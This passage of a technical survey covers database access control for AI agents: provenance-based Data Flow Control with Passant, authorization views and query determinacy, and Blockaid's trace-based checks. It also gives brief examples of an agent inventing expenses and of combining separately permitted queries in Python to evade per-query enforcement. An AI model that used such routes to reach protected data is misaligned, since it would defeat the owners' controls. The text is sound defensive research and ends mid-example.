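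To express such policies, Summers uses *provenance*, a record of which stored rows contributed to each row of an answer. Call the Budget row in Events *e* and the two attendances at it *a₁* and *a₂*. The provenance of the Budget figure is

*e·a₁ + e·a₂*.

A product means the database needed both rows, here to connect an event with an attendance. A sum means several such combinations contributed to the result.

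The same query can have differently written provenance. Before running a query, the database's optimizer chooses an order for the steps, depending for example on the sizes of the tables. It might count the attendances for each event first and only then look up the titles. The provenance then becomes

*e·(a₁ + a₂)*.

The figure is 2 either way, but the first expression mentions four rows and the second mentions three. A policy that counted these mentions might accept the query at first, then reject it after the table grew and the optimizer chose a different plan. Whoever writes the policy can't prevent this, since the queries don't exist yet at that point.

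Summers solves the problem by multiplying out the brackets. Both expressions then give the same two products, *e·a₁* and *e·a₂*. Each product, called a *monomial*, stands for one combination of stored rows that contributed to the answer. A Data Flow Control policy may refer only to the collection of monomials, so the optimizer's choices can't affect it. The policy names the tables it covers, computes a value from the monomials, such as a count, sum or maximum, and tests that value. If the test fails, the database removes the offending row, replaces it or cancels the whole query, as the policy specifies.

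### The tax example and the rewriter

The main example in *Data Flow Control* is an agent that prepares a tax return. It reads a table of receipts, estimates how much of each purchase was for business, and inserts the results into a table of expenses. American tax law generally allows a business to deduct at most 50% of the cost of a meal. In the policy language that Summers designed, the rule is

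```
SOURCE Receipts SINK Expenses
CONSTRAINT Receipts.cat != 'Meal' OR Expenses.biz_use <= 50%
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

The first line applies the rule to every command that moves data from Receipts to Expenses. The second compares the receipt's stored category with the percentage the agent wants to enter. If the agent tries to deduct more than half of a dinner, the database leaves that row out of Expenses and inserts the others. A row filter couldn't enforce this rule, because the agent is allowed to read the receipt and write to Expenses, and the violation depends on how the new row relates to the receipt.

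Another policy requires every expense to come from a receipt with the same number. If the agent invents a Porsche purchase, the database cancels the command. But both rules are only as reliable as the receipts. If someone has filed the dinner under "Supplies", the 50% limit doesn't apply. Summers therefore lets a policy use a language model to check whether a receipt is for a meal, but the result depends on the model's judgement.

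Summers enforces the policies with Passant, a program that rewrites each query before the database runs it. The obvious method would be to record the full provenance of every answer and check it afterwards, but this can make queries thousands of times slower. Passant instead adds the policy's calculation to the query itself. For the attendance figures, the addition is one line at the end:

```
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT a.user_id) >= 2
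```

The database now counts distinct users as well as attendances and drops any attendance count that covers fewer than two users. It returns 2 for Budget and omits the party.

For longer queries, Passant works in two passes. It first goes through the policy to find the aggregates it needs and the tables they come from. It then carries these aggregates through the steps of the query, combining them when the query joins two tables and merging them within each group when the query groups rows. At the end it tests the results and removes the extra columns. This works for aggregates that the database can compute in parts, such as sums, counts and maximums. For other calculations, Passant uses slower methods that record some of the provenance.

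Silently removing rows can mislead the agent, just as a row filter can. An agent that adds up the remaining attendance figures gets 2 instead of 3. Cancelling the query avoids this, but then one small group also blocks all the other figures.

### Speed and comparison with language models

Summers tested Passant on queries from the TPC-H benchmark with five database engines: DuckDB, Umbra, PostgreSQL, DataFusion and SQL Server. The policy set a minimum for the largest quantity among the order lines behind each answer. Every answer met it, so the policy removed no rows. Summers expected this kind of policy to slow queries the most, because removing rows leaves the database less to process. Averaged over the queries, Passant's main method added almost no time on any engine, and on Umbra the queries ran faster with the policy than without it.

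In a closer look at DuckDB, enforcing policies added less than 10% to the running time of every query except one. That query only checks whether a matching row exists, so the database can normally stop at the first match, but to enforce a policy it has to find all the matches. For comparison, rewriting queries to record the full provenance increased the running time of two of the benchmark queries by between 2,000% and 75,000%.

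These results are for a single simple policy, but adding more policies need not increase the running time much. If a million users each set a minimum group size for their data, Passant only has to check the largest minimum, since a group that meets it meets all the others. In Summers's test, increasing the number of such policies to a million did not change the running time. Policies that contain "or" are harder to simplify.

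Summers also compared Passant with language models acting as checkers, using 13 TPC-H queries and between 1 and 32 simple policies, such as "the average quantity is at most 30". The models received each query and the first 100 rows of its result. Passant was always correct and was orders of magnitude faster, while the models became less reliable as the number of policies and the amount of data grew. However, the policies concerned the stored rows behind each result, which the models often couldn't see. A model that could run its own queries would have had a better chance.

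The result was closer when the model had all the information it needed. Summers set up 1,000 items that could move from state A to B, and from B to A or C, but could not leave C. Of 1,000 attempted updates, 30% broke these rules. GPT-5.2 and Passant both blocked every invalid update and allowed every valid one, but Passant was about 100 times faster. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.2, so for simple rules like these, Passant's advantages are its speed, its cost and the guarantee that it applies the same rule every time.

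### Queries and sequences outside the guarantee

Passant handles only *monotonic* queries in SQL-92, an older version of the SQL standard. A query is monotonic if adding rows to the database can never remove a row from its answer. The query for Ben's events is monotonic, but the query for colleagues who share no event with him isn't, because Chi drops out of the answer when she signs up for the budget meeting. Chi is in the answer because certain rows don't exist, and researchers haven't agreed on how to describe the provenance of such an answer. Passant also excludes recursive queries, such as one that follows a chain of shared events of any length. A system that relies on Passant alone for sound enforcement has to refuse these queries, so the assistant can't ask some of the questions that made SQL more useful than a set of fixed tools.

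Passant also checks each query separately. Stonebraker and Wong decided against a minimum group size in 1974, because a user can ask for a group's average salary with and without one person and work out that person's salary. The hospital's rule has a similar gap. It forbids queries that combine profiles with health records, but an agent can fetch the profiles with one permitted query and the records with another, then match the customer numbers in a few lines of Python. Summers leaves policies that cover several queries to future work.

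## Authorization views and the limits of deciding what they permit

A database with row filters answers every query, even when the filtered answer is misleading. Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues proposed an alternative, the *non-Truman model*, in *Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control* (2004). An administrator defines authorization views, which together specify what a user may learn. Users write queries over the ordinary tables and don't have to mention the views. For each query, the database checks whether the views alone contain enough information to answer it. If they do, it runs the query unchanged on the full data. Otherwise it returns an error.

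Four views, taken from a similar calendar example in *Blockaid* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2022), express Ben's policy. The database fills in Ben's number, 2, from his login.

| View | Definition | Current contents |
|---|---|---|
| V₁, all users | `SELECT * FROM Users` | (1, Ana), (2, Ben), (3, Chi) |
| V₂, Ben's attendances | `SELECT * FROM Attendances WHERE user_id = 2` | (2, 5) |
| V₃, events Ben attends | `SELECT * FROM Events WHERE id IN (SELECT event_id FROM V2)` | (5, Budget) |
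| V₄, attendees of those events | `SELECT * FROM Attendances WHERE event_id IN (SELECT event_id FROM V2)` | (1, 5), (2, 5) |

The views contain the same rows that the row filters let through, but the database now rejects Ben's count of all events because the views don't show how many events he doesn't attend. Under the filters, that count came out as 1. The database also rejects the query for users who attend no event, which returned the false answer Chi under the filters. It accepts the query for colleagues who share no event with Ben, since removing the people in V₄ from those in V₁ always gives the right answer.

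The assistant can therefore trust any answer it gets, but it has to write more precise queries. The filters reduce the result of `SELECT title FROM Events` to Budget. The non-Truman model rejects the query until the assistant adds the condition that Ben attends the event.

### Unconditional and conditional validity

Rizvi and colleagues call a query *valid* if the views suffice to answer it, and they distinguish two kinds of validity. Let *V(D)* be the contents of all the views on database *D*. A query *Q* is *unconditionally valid* if some query *R* that reads only the views gives the same answer on every database:

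*Q(D) = R(V(D))* for every *D*.

This query for the names of everyone who shares an event with Ben is an example:

```
SELECT DISTINCT u.name
FROM Users u
JOIN Attendances a  ON a.user_id = u.id
JOIN Attendances me ON me.event_id = a.event_id
WHERE me.user_id = 2
```

V₄ lists the attendees of Ben's events and V₁ has their names, so *R* can be

```
SELECT DISTINCT u.name
FROM V1 u JOIN V4 a ON a.user_id = u.id
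```

Both return Ana and Ben on the current calendar, and they agree on every other calendar too.

The query `SELECT title FROM Events WHERE id = 5` is not unconditionally valid. In a calendar where Ben doesn't attend event 5, the views don't contain its title. But V₂ currently contains the row (2, 5), so Ben attends event 5 on every database with the same view contents. On all of these, `SELECT title FROM V3 WHERE id = 5` gives the right answer. A query is *conditionally valid* on *D* if some *R* satisfies

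*Q(D′) = R(V(D′))* for every *D′* with *V(D′) = V(D)*.

The same query for event 6 is not valid in either sense. Let *D* be the real calendar and *D′* a copy in which event 6 is called Picnic. The views have the same contents on both, so any *R* returns the same answer on both, but the correct answer is Party on *D* and Picnic on *D′*.

### What a rejection reveals

Error messages can leak information. Suppose a database ran each query first and rejected it only if the answer contained a hidden row. Ben would get an error for event 6 and an empty answer for event 7, which doesn't exist. He could find every hidden event by trying one number after another.

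Conditional validity prevents this, because its definition refers to *D* only through *V(D)*. If two databases have the same view contents, the system accepts the same queries on both. It also rejects Ben's query for event 7, since some database with the same view contents has an event 7 that he doesn't attend. When the system accepts a query, the two databases give the same answer, because both answers equal *R(V(D))*. So the system is "secure" in the sense of Wang and colleagues. It is also truthful, because it runs accepted queries on the full data.

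Zhang and Mendelzon's *Authorization Views and Conditional Query Containment* gives an example in which the system rejects a query even though no relevant data is hidden from the user. Employee 88 may see all progress reports on her own projects, and she asks who has reported progress on both project XP1 and project XP2. If her view contains a report on each project by employee 99, she must be working on both, so the system accepts the query. If she works on both projects but nobody has filed a report, her view is empty, just as it would be if she worked on neither, so the system rejects the query. If she also has a view that lists who works on which project, the system accepts the query, because she can work out that there are no reports and the answer must be empty.

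### Determinacy and rewriting

The definition of validity requires a query *R* over the views but leaves open which language *R* may use. Nash, Segoufin and Vianu (2010), in *Views and Queries*, therefore separate two properties. Views *determine* a query if their contents fix its answer, so that for any two databases

if *V(D₁) = V(D₂)*, then *Q(D₁) = Q(D₂)*.

A query has a *rewriting* in a given language if some query *R* in that language computes its answer from the views. Any query with a rewriting is determined. Conversely, if the views determine a query, a program can always compute the answer from their contents by searching through all finite databases until it finds one with the same view contents, then running the query on it. This is too slow to be practical, and a query language such as SQL may have no way to do it.

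The gap between the two properties already appears with *conjunctive queries*, whose formulas use only table entries, equations, "and" and "exists". In SQL, these are SELECT DISTINCT queries that join tables and test for equality. The query for names above is conjunctive, and so are all four views. Database researchers had generally believed that if conjunctive views determine a conjunctive query, the query also has a conjunctive rewriting. Nash and colleagues found a counterexample and also describe a simpler one by Foto Afrati.

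Suppose a table lists direct flights between cities. One view lists all pairs of cities connected by a route of exactly three flights, and another does the same for four flights. The query asks for pairs connected by exactly five flights. The views determine it, because five flights lead from *x* to *y* if and only if there is a city *z* such that

- four flights lead from *x* to *z*, and
- from every city that is three flights away from *z*, four flights lead to *y*.

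To see this, suppose first that a five-flight route leads from *x* to *y*, and let *z* be the last stop before *y*. Four flights lead from *x* to *z*, and anyone who can reach *z* in three flights can take the last flight and reach *y* in four. Now suppose instead that some city *z* meets both conditions. The first stop on the route from *x* to *z* is three flights from *z*, so *y* can be reached in four flights from that stop and in five from *x*.

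This rewriting uses "every", which conjunctive queries can't express, and no conjunctive query over the views gives the same answers. Suppose one network has a single route, A→B→C→D→E→F. Its three-flight view contains the pairs AD, BE and CF, and its four-flight view contains AE and BF. In a second network, each of these five pairs has its own separate route of the same length through new cities. The second network's views contain the same five pairs and some others, but nobody can fly from A to F, because the routes from A end at D and E and no flights leave either city. The views have therefore gained rows while the answer has lost AF. This can't happen with a conjunctive query over the views, because conjunctive queries are monotonic, which means that adding rows never removes an answer.

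Nash and colleagues proved that, for views and queries in the full relational calculus, a language able to rewrite every determined query must be able to express every computable query. Some questions can therefore be answered from the views but not by any ordinary query over them. To answer these, an assistant would have to download the views' contents and write a program.

### Why determinacy is undecidable

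Nash and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide determinacy for views and queries that combine conjunctive queries with "or". The question stayed open longer for conjunctive queries without "or". Gogacz and Marcinkowski's *The Hunt for a Red Spider* (2015) proves that determinacy is undecidable for these queries if databases may be infinite, and their *Red Spider Meets a Rainworm* (2016) extends the result to finite databases. The finite case needed a separate proof because some views determine a query on every finite database but not on every infinite one.

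The first proof starts from a procedure that tests determinacy by trying to build a counterexample. The procedure builds two databases, green and red, that must end up with the same view contents. The green one starts with just enough rows to produce one answer to the query, and the red one starts empty. Whenever a view has a row on one database but not on the other, the procedure adds rows to the other that produce it, inventing new values for whatever the view hides. If the query comes to return the original answer on the red database, the views determine the query, because the procedure added only what the views required. If the procedure stops before that happens, the two databases are a counterexample.

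For the title of event 6, the green database starts with a row (6, *t*) in Events. None of Ben's views contains this row, so there is nothing to copy and the process stops. The views therefore don't determine the query.

For the five-flight query, the green database starts with the route from A to F. Copying its view rows produces a red database just like the second network above. Let G be the first stop on the red route from A to E. The copying then continues:

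1. Three red flights lead from G to E, so the green database needs a three-flight route from G to E.
2. The green database also has a flight from E to F, so four green flights now lead from G to F. The red database needs a four-flight route from G to F.
3. The red database already has a flight from A to G. Five red flights now lead from A to F, which is the original answer.

However, each round of copying can introduce new values, which can create new view rows to copy. Nash and colleagues give a small example in which the copying never ends. So the procedure can confirm that views determine a query, but it may run forever if they don't.

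Gogacz and Marcinkowski showed that no algorithm can decide determinacy in every case. They used the copying between the databases to imitate a word puzzle called a *Thue system*. The puzzle has a list of exchanges, such as "ab for ba", that work in both directions, and the task is to decide whether they can turn one given word into another. The copying also works in both directions, and they constructed views for which it carries out the exchanges of any given puzzle. The original answer appears in the red database exactly when the first word can be turned into the second. An algorithm for determinacy would therefore solve every such puzzle, which no algorithm can do.

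### Decidable cases

Algorithms do exist for narrower classes. Głuch, Marcinkowski and Ostropolski-Nalewaja (2018), in *The First Order Truth behind Undecidability of Regular Path Queries Determinacy*, date the oldest result, for one conjunctive view and one conjunctive query, to about 30 years earlier. Nash and colleagues added single-column views and the case where the views and the query are all yes/no questions. Francis, in *View-Based Query Determinacy for Walk-Based Semantics*, also lists chains like the flight routes, and conjunctive queries and views that return every value they use. Francis regards the narrowness of these classes as a sign of how hard the general problem is.

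*A Decidable Case of Query Determinacy* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives a newer result that comes closer to access control. It allows views that each read one table, filter its rows and drop some columns. The query may join several tables but use each only once. The test for determinacy considers every combination of rows that could produce an answer. Each row in the combination must appear in some view, and any other row that looks the same in that view must lead to the same answer. An SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas about numbers and other data, can check this condition if the filters are simple enough.

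Only two of Ben's four views, V₁ and V₂, have this form, because V₃ and V₄ each contain a join. The query for names doesn't qualify either, because it uses Attendances twice. Zhang, Panda and colleagues acknowledge that views in real applications often contain joins.

Small extensions can make a decidable class undecidable. Głuch and colleagues proved that adding "or" to the chains does this. Decidability also depends on whether answers keep duplicate rows, as SQL does by default. For yes/no questions that combine conjunctive queries with "or", determinacy is trivial to decide if duplicates are removed. If they are kept, the answer to such a question is the number of ways to satisfy it, and *Determinacy of Real Conjunctive Queries. The Boolean Case* (2021) shows that determinacy becomes undecidable. It remains decidable with duplicates if the questions don't use "or".

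### Checking against the current contents

Determinacy concerns all possible view contents, but a database that receives a query needs to consider only the current ones. Zhang and Mendelzon give an exact algorithm for deciding conditional validity for conjunctive queries and views. It adds to the query everything that the current view contents imply and then looks for a rewriting.

To find the title of event 5, the query looks for a row (5, *t*) in Events. The algorithm adds the rows that must exist given the view contents, including (5, Budget) in Events and (2, 5) in Attendances. It then rules out any values that would give a view an extra row. Since Ben attends event 5, the row (5, *t*) must appear in V₃, so *t* can only be Budget. The expanded query can be rewritten over V₃, so the algorithm accepts the original query. For event 6, nothing links Ben to the event. The value of *t* remains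 undetermined and no view covers the row, so the algorithm rejects the query.

The search for a rewriting is finite, because if any rewriting exists, one exists with no more table entries than the original query. Comparing queries is the hard part. One query is *conditionally contained* in another if, on every database with the given view contents, all its answers are also answers to the other. Two queries are conditionally equivalent if each is conditionally contained in the other.

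Without views, testing whether one conjunctive query is contained in another means finding a single suitable match between their variables, which is an NP-complete problem. With views, the unknown values in a query may or may not coincide with values in the view contents, and a match has to exist in every case. Zhang and Mendelzon proved that this version of the problem is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Solving a problem in NP means deciding whether a solution exists that a computer can check quickly, while solving one in Π₂ᵖ means deciding whether such a solution exists for every one of a possibly huge number of cases.

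Completeness means that conditional containment is as hard as any problem in Π₂ᵖ. It has a polynomial-time algorithm only if P = NP, which would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The number of cases in Zhang and Mendelzon's algorithm can grow exponentially, but the completeness result doesn't prove that every algorithm needs exponential time. The result also describes the worst case, and most queries are short. But Zhang and Mendelzon count the view contents as part of the input, and a view can have millions of rows, so even reading it for every check could take longer than running the query.

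### What a sound checker has to give up

A sound checker that handles arbitrary conjunctive views and always gives an answer must reject infinitely many unconditionally valid queries, just as a sound program checker must reject infinitely many harmless programs. Conditional validity has an exact test for conjunctive queries, but a system without the computing resources to run that test must also reject some valid queries.

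Rizvi and colleagues accept this loss. They use inference rules to show that a query is valid, and build the rules into the database's optimizer, which already generates equivalent versions of a query to find a fast one. Zhang and Mendelzon point out that the rules are incomplete, so the system rejects some queries that are valid but that it can't prove valid. The error an assistant gets therefore doesn't show whether the policy forbids the query or the checker failed to recognise a permitted one. In the second case, another wording may work.

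A designer can also choose a smaller class of queries that the checker can handle exactly. Deciding whether a conjunctive query has a conjunctive rewriting is only NP-complete. A system that requires such a rewriting accepts the query for names but rejects the five-flight query, even though the views determine its answer.

If Ben's assistant may query only the views and not the tables behind them, the checker only has to read the table names, as with `MyEvents`. The assistant would get the title of event 5 with `SELECT title FROM V3 WHERE id = 5`. If it queried V₃ for event 6, the result would be empty, which is correct because Ben attends no event with that number.

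Most databases already support this arrangement. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues point out a drawback: programmers have to work out which views to use for each query, which is not how they normally write web applications. An assistant would have to do the same, which is easy for a title and hard for the five-flight query. Some determined queries can't be written in the calculus over the views. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues built Blockaid, which lets applications keep querying the ordinary tables and judges each query by the trace of earlier queries and answers instead of the full view contents.

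## Blockaid and checks that depend on earlier queries

Blockaid sits between a web application and its database and checks every SQL query against authorization views. Zhang and colleagues designed it for applications whose programmers already write access checks by hand. A typical page first checks whether the user may see an item and then fetches it. If a programmer forgets the check, the page can show private data. Blockaid leaves these checks in the application and ensures they are sufficient. As in the non-Truman model, a query either runs unchanged or fails with an error.

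Blockaid keeps a trace of the application's queries and their results during each web request, such as a page load, and clears it when the request ends. Blockaid can't query the database itself, so its only information about the current contents of the views comes from the trace.

### The title of event 5

Suppose Ben's assistant sends a single query:

```
SELECT title FROM Events WHERE id = 5
```

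This query is conditionally valid because Ben attends event 5, but Blockaid blocks it because nothing in the trace shows that he does.

The assistant can get the title by checking Ben's attendance first:

```
SELECT * FROM Attendances WHERE user_id = 2 AND event_id = 5
SELECT title FROM Events WHERE id = 5
```

V₂ covers the attendance query whatever the database contains, so Blockaid accepts it, and the database returns (2, 5). This row means that Ben attends event 5, and V₃ contains the event's title in every calendar where he does, so Blockaid accepts the title query. If the assistant makes the same queries for event 6, the attendance query returns no row and Blockaid blocks the title query.

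### Trace determinacy

Write the trace as *(Q₁, O₁), ..., (Qₙ, Oₙ)*, where *Oᵢ* is the result of query *Qᵢ*. A new query *Q* is *compliant* given this trace if the following holds for every two databases *D₁* and *D₂* that satisfy the schema's constraints:

if *V(D₁) = V(D₂)* for every view *V*, and *Qᵢ(D₁) = Qᵢ(D₂) = Oᵢ* for every *i*,
then *Q(D₁) = Q(D₂)*.

In words, the new query must return the same result on any two databases that have the same view contents and would both have produced the answers seen so far. Zhang and colleagues call this property *trace determinacy*. Ordinary determinacy is the special case where the trace is empty, so trace determinacy is also undecidable for conjunctive queries and views.

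The title query isn't compliant on its own, because event 5 can have different titles in two calendars where Ben attends nothing. Once the trace contains the row (2, 5), it rules out both calendars, and no other pair of calendars shows a violation.

As with conditional validity, an error reveals nothing hidden, because Blockaid decides without using any data that the application hasn't already received.

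### Sufficient and necessary

The checks are meant to ensure that the program as a whole satisfies *noninterference*. What the program shows a user may depend on the user's identity, the request and the contents of the views, but on nothing else in the database. If two databases have the same view contents, the program must produce the same output on both for the same user and request.

Zhang and colleagues proved that allowing only compliant queries is sufficient for this. When the same program runs on two databases with the same view contents, both runs proceed identically until the program sends a query. If the enforcer blocks it, both runs stop with the same error. If the enforcer allows it, the query is compliant, so both databases return the same answer and the runs stay identical. The same reasoning applies to every later query, so the outputs are equal.

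The program can be anything, including Python code that an agent writes after seeing earlier answers. The proof assumes a deterministic program, and a language model's output is usually partly random. But the proof also works for each fixed sequence of random choices, provided the choices don't depend on hidden data.

Compliance is also necessary for any enforcer that decides from the user, the query and the trace alone. Suppose it allows a noncompliant query *Q* after a trace of queries that it also allowed. Then there are two databases with the same view contents that both match the trace but give different answers to *Q*. A program could send the queries in the trace, ignore their results, send *Q* and display the answer. The enforcer would allow every step on both databases, so the program's output would depend on hidden data. An enforcer that can't inspect the program can't rule this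 out.

As a result, Blockaid also blocks some programs that would never show anything forbidden. When a user opens an order in the online shop software Spree, the original code fetches the order and only then checks whether the user may see it. Blockaid blocks the fetch if nothing has yet established that the order belongs to the user. Like the monitors that Schneider analysed, Blockaid can't enforce a rule about information flow exactly, so it enforces the stricter rule that the program must not read data the user isn't allowed to see.

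An enforcer that could query the database itself could allow more queries. For example, it could look up Ben's attendance and then accept the title query even if the application hadn't checked attendance first. Zhang and colleagues rejected this design because Blockaid would have to either determine which lookups it needs, which is difficult, or fetch everything the user may see, which is inefficient. They also consider a title query without a prior check a likely bug, since it could leak data if the application ran without Blockaid. The second reason matters less for an agent whose queries always pass through the enforcer.

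### From a query to a proof

For each query, Blockaid first searches a cache of earlier decisions. If it finds no match, it checks whether the query reads only columns that some view reveals for the whole table. For example, V₁ reveals the whole Users table, so Blockaid immediately accepts any query that reads only that table. It sends all other queries to SMT solvers.

The solvers work on logical formulas, and some SQL operations have no direct counterpart in logic. Blockaid replaces a query that uses such an operation with one that reveals at least as much. It turns a sum into the list of numbers to add up, and it ignores a LIMIT on the number of rows. If the replacement is compliant, so is the original, but Blockaid may reject a compliant query because its replacement reveals too much.

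Blockaid then uses the translation behind Codd's theorem to write a formula that describes a violation, which is a pair of databases that have the same view contents and both match the trace but give different results for the query. If a solver proves that no such pair exists, the query is compliant and Blockaid forwards it to the database. Blockaid blocks the query if a solver finds such a pair, which is a counterexample to compliance, or if no solver finishes within five seconds.

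This time limit makes the undecidable problem manageable because Blockaid accepts a query only if it has a proof that the query is allowed. If a solver runs out of time, Ben may not get an answer, but he won't see a hidden row. To reduce the number of such failures, Blockaid runs three different solvers in parallel, one of them in six configurations.

It also makes the proofs easier by checking a stricter condition, *strong compliance*, which replaces the equations with inclusions. A query *Q* is strongly compliant if *Q(D₁)* is contained in *Q(D₂)* whenever each view's contents on *D₁* are contained in its contents on *D₂* and *D₁* would return at least the rows in the trace. Every strongly compliant query is compliant, because swapping *D₁* and *D₂* gives the inclusion in the other direction.

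The stricter condition excludes queries whose answers can shrink when the views gain rows, such as the query for colleagues who share no event with Ben. Blockaid would therefore reject that query, although the row filters and the non-Truman model both answer it correctly. The assistant can still find these colleagues by running two accepted queries, one for all users and one for all attendees of Ben's events, then removing the attendees from the list of users in Python.

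### Decision templates

Solvers often need hundreds of milliseconds for a query, and a page may need dozens of queries. Storing exact queries and traces would save little time, since each user and each event produces different ones. Blockaid instead generalises each proof into a *decision template* that covers similar cases. After proving that Ben may see the title of event 5, it would proceed as follows:

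1. It removes every entry from the trace that the proof doesn't need. If the assistant had also looked up Ben's name, that entry would go.
2. It replaces the numbers with variables. The trace now shows that user *x* attends event *y*, and the query asks for the title of event *z*.
3. It lists simple conditions that were true in this case: *x* = 2, *x* is the current user, *y* = 5, *z* = 5 and *y* = *z*.
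4. It searches for the smallest set of conditions that still guarantees compliance. Here, it is enough that *x* is the current user and *y* = *z*.
5. It uses the solvers to verify the template for all values and all databases, because the search in the previous steps considers only very small tables.

The result applies to every user and every event:

```
If this query has returned a row:
    SELECT * FROM Attendances
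    WHERE user_id = [current user] AND event_id = [e]
then allow:
    SELECT title FROM Events WHERE id = [e]
```

Blockaid stores the template in its cache so that it can accept later matching queries without calling a solver. It doesn't store rejections, because Zhang and colleagues expect programmers to remove most forbidden queries during testing.

Some templates are narrower than necessary, such as one from Spree that applied only to orders with exactly three product variants. Templates can also expose mistakes in a policy. For the course software Autolab, Blockaid produced one that let an instructor of one course see the assignments of all courses, which is how Zhang and colleagues found that one of their views was missing a condition.

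### Tests on three applications

Zhang and colleagues tested Blockaid on Spree, Autolab and the social network diaspora\*. Their policies contained 84 views for Spree, 57 for Autolab and 108 for diaspora\*. They changed 64 lines of code in Spree, 96 in Autolab and 19 in diaspora\*, mainly so that the applications would fetch less data before checking permissions. Some changes replaced SQL that Blockaid doesn't support.

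The evaluation covered five pages per application. When the cache already contained a template for every query, Blockaid increased the median page loading time by 2% to 12% compared with the modified application. Without the cache, some pages became unusably slow.

| Page | Without Blockaid | With cached decisions | Without the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| diaspora\*: a simple post | 169 ms | 174 ms | 2.5 s |
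| Spree: shopping cart | 118 ms | 124 ms | 7.6 s |
| Spree: a previous order | 164 ms | 173 ms | 39 s |
| Autolab: an assignment | 103 ms | 115 ms | 3.5 s |
| Autolab: grades of 51 students | 474 ms | 504 ms | 72 s |

Starting with an empty cache was usually even slower than having no cache, because Blockaid also had to generate the templates. These delays matter in practice because the first user to open a new kind of page has to wait for the solvers.

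Blockaid didn't falsely reject any query in these tests, but Zhang and colleagues had adapted the applications beforehand, and every query was compliant. The tests therefore show that Blockaid can serve ordinary web pages, not how often it would reject harmless queries from applications that hadn't been adapted.

Writing the policies took longer than changing the code. One researcher spent about a month on the policy for Spree, mostly working out what the application was supposed to allow. In *Extracting Database Access-Control Policies From Web Applications*, Zhang, Bali and colleagues (2026) later found that the handwritten Autolab policy gave course assistants too much access, and that one of the code changes had silently disabled a check on exam submissions.

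### Limits

Blockaid checks only reads, so an assistant that can also cancel meetings or change attendances needs a separate check for those actions. Blockaid doesn't support GROUP BY, EXISTS or most outer joins, so Ben's assistant couldn't ask for the number of attendees at each of his events in one query. It would have to fetch the attendances and count them itself.

The guarantee also requires that all data reach the application through queries that Blockaid can check. Developers can extend it to stored copies of query results and, to a limited extent, to files. Blockaid doesn't address side channels, such as how long a page takes to load. It also assumes that the answers in the trace remain true until the request ends. This is reasonable for a page that loads in a fraction of a second, but an agent may work for hours. If Ana removes Ben from the budget meeting while the assistant is working,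 an old attendance row in the trace would still let the assistant read the event's new title. Clearing the trace more often would avoid this, but the assistant would then have to repeat its attendance checks.

### Queries written by agents

Blockaid's speed depends on the assumptions that an application's queries recur and that few of them break the policy. A web application sends queries that a programmer wrote in advance, with different numbers filled in, but an agent writes its own queries. Zhang and colleagues didn't test Blockaid with agents, so we have to infer how well it suits them from studies of the SQL that models write.

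These studies suggest that a cache would help, but less than it does for web applications. In *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?*, Li, Mimno and Jo (2026) analysed 20,489 queries for 376 databases, most of them from benchmarks in which a model turns a question into SQL. After they removed names and values, 1,616 patterns covered 70% of the queries. But about 60% of the 6,699 patterns occurred only once, and these made up roughly a fifth of all queries. Blockaid's templates keep the names of tables and columns, so Blockaid would need more templates to cover the same queries. On the other hand, an assistant's queries to one company's database would probably repeat more often than queries drawn from 376 databases.

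In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini attempt each problem in a benchmark 50 times. They broke the resulting query plans into parts and found that distinct parts often made up less than 10% to 20% of the total. This repetition would help a database that reuses partial results, but Blockaid matches whole queries, so it may need a new proof when an agent combines familiar parts in a new way or words the same query differently. Summers's Passant avoids this problem because it rewrites every query by the same rules, without a solver or a cache of decisions.

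A missing template may not slow an agent down much, though. In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model sent an average of 12.7 SQL queries per task. If the solvers took 300 milliseconds for each, they would add about four seconds to the task. That is far too slow for a web page but acceptable for an agent that spends much longer generating text. If every query reached the five-second limit, the delay would be about a minute. The greater risk is that unfamiliar queries are also harder to prove safe, so more of them time out and Blockaid rejects them.

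The unsupported parts of SQL could be a bigger obstacle. *FactGate* (Wu, 2026) tests a different system, which limits how much data an agent can obtain during a task. That system supports grouping but not "or", subqueries or outer joins, and it could handle 55% of the 40 statements written by language models and set aside for testing. The figure for Blockaid would differ, since Blockaid supports "or" but not grouping. But an agent has to find another wording each time it writes an unsupported query, while web programmers can rewrite a few such queries before release.

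The assumption that violations are rare fits agents least well. o3 averaged 12.7 queries per task, of which about seven explored the tables and columns and only 1.3 attempted the complete answer. Agents often explore a table by requesting a few sample rows, for example with `SELECT * FROM Events LIMIT 5`. Blockaid has to block this query because the sample could include events that Ben doesn't attend. Since it doesn't store rejections, it would call the solvers again each time an agent repeated the query. Solvers are also often worse at finding counterexamples than at proving that none exist, so many of these rejections could take the full five seconds.

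Developers could reduce violations by including the view definitions in the agent's instructions. Blockaid's guarantee would still hold, since it assumes the policy is public. Liu and colleagues found that hints about which columns were relevant reduced o3's queries from 12.7 to 10.4 per task, but they didn't test hints about permissions.

An agent also needs to know what to do after Blockaid rejects a query. Blockaid could return the counterexample, which is a pair of databases, but *Access Control for Database Applications* (Zhang, Panda and Shenker, 2023) points out that this is hard to act on. The paper proposes a tool that would instead suggest a narrower query or a missing access check. If a query for the title of event 5 were rejected, the tool would suggest checking whether Ben attends the event. The proposal is meant for human programmers, but an agent could run the suggested check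 immediately and then repeat its query. The suggestion would reveal no hidden data if the tool derived it only from the policy, the query and the trace.

For both agents and web applications, the trace can only add permissions. Each answer rules out some databases, so there are fewer pairs of databases on which a new query has to return the same answer, and a query that was compliant before remains compliant. Blockaid can therefore express the rule "Ben may see an event's title once he is known to attend it", but not the hospital's rule that a doctor who has read the customer profiles may no longer read the matching health records.

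## Permitted actions that together reveal protected data

Facts that are harmless separately can reveal protected data when combined. Databases that give out only statistics are an early example. Suppose a company has ten employees and lets anyone ask for the total salary of a group, but not one person's salary. The database rejects queries about groups of fewer than three people. It also rejects queries about groups of more than seven, because subtracting the total for nine employees from the total for all ten would reveal the tenth salary.

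Ben's assistant asks for two totals, in thousands of dollars:

| Group | Size | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 4 | 400 |
| Engineers who joined before 2026 | 3 | 310 |

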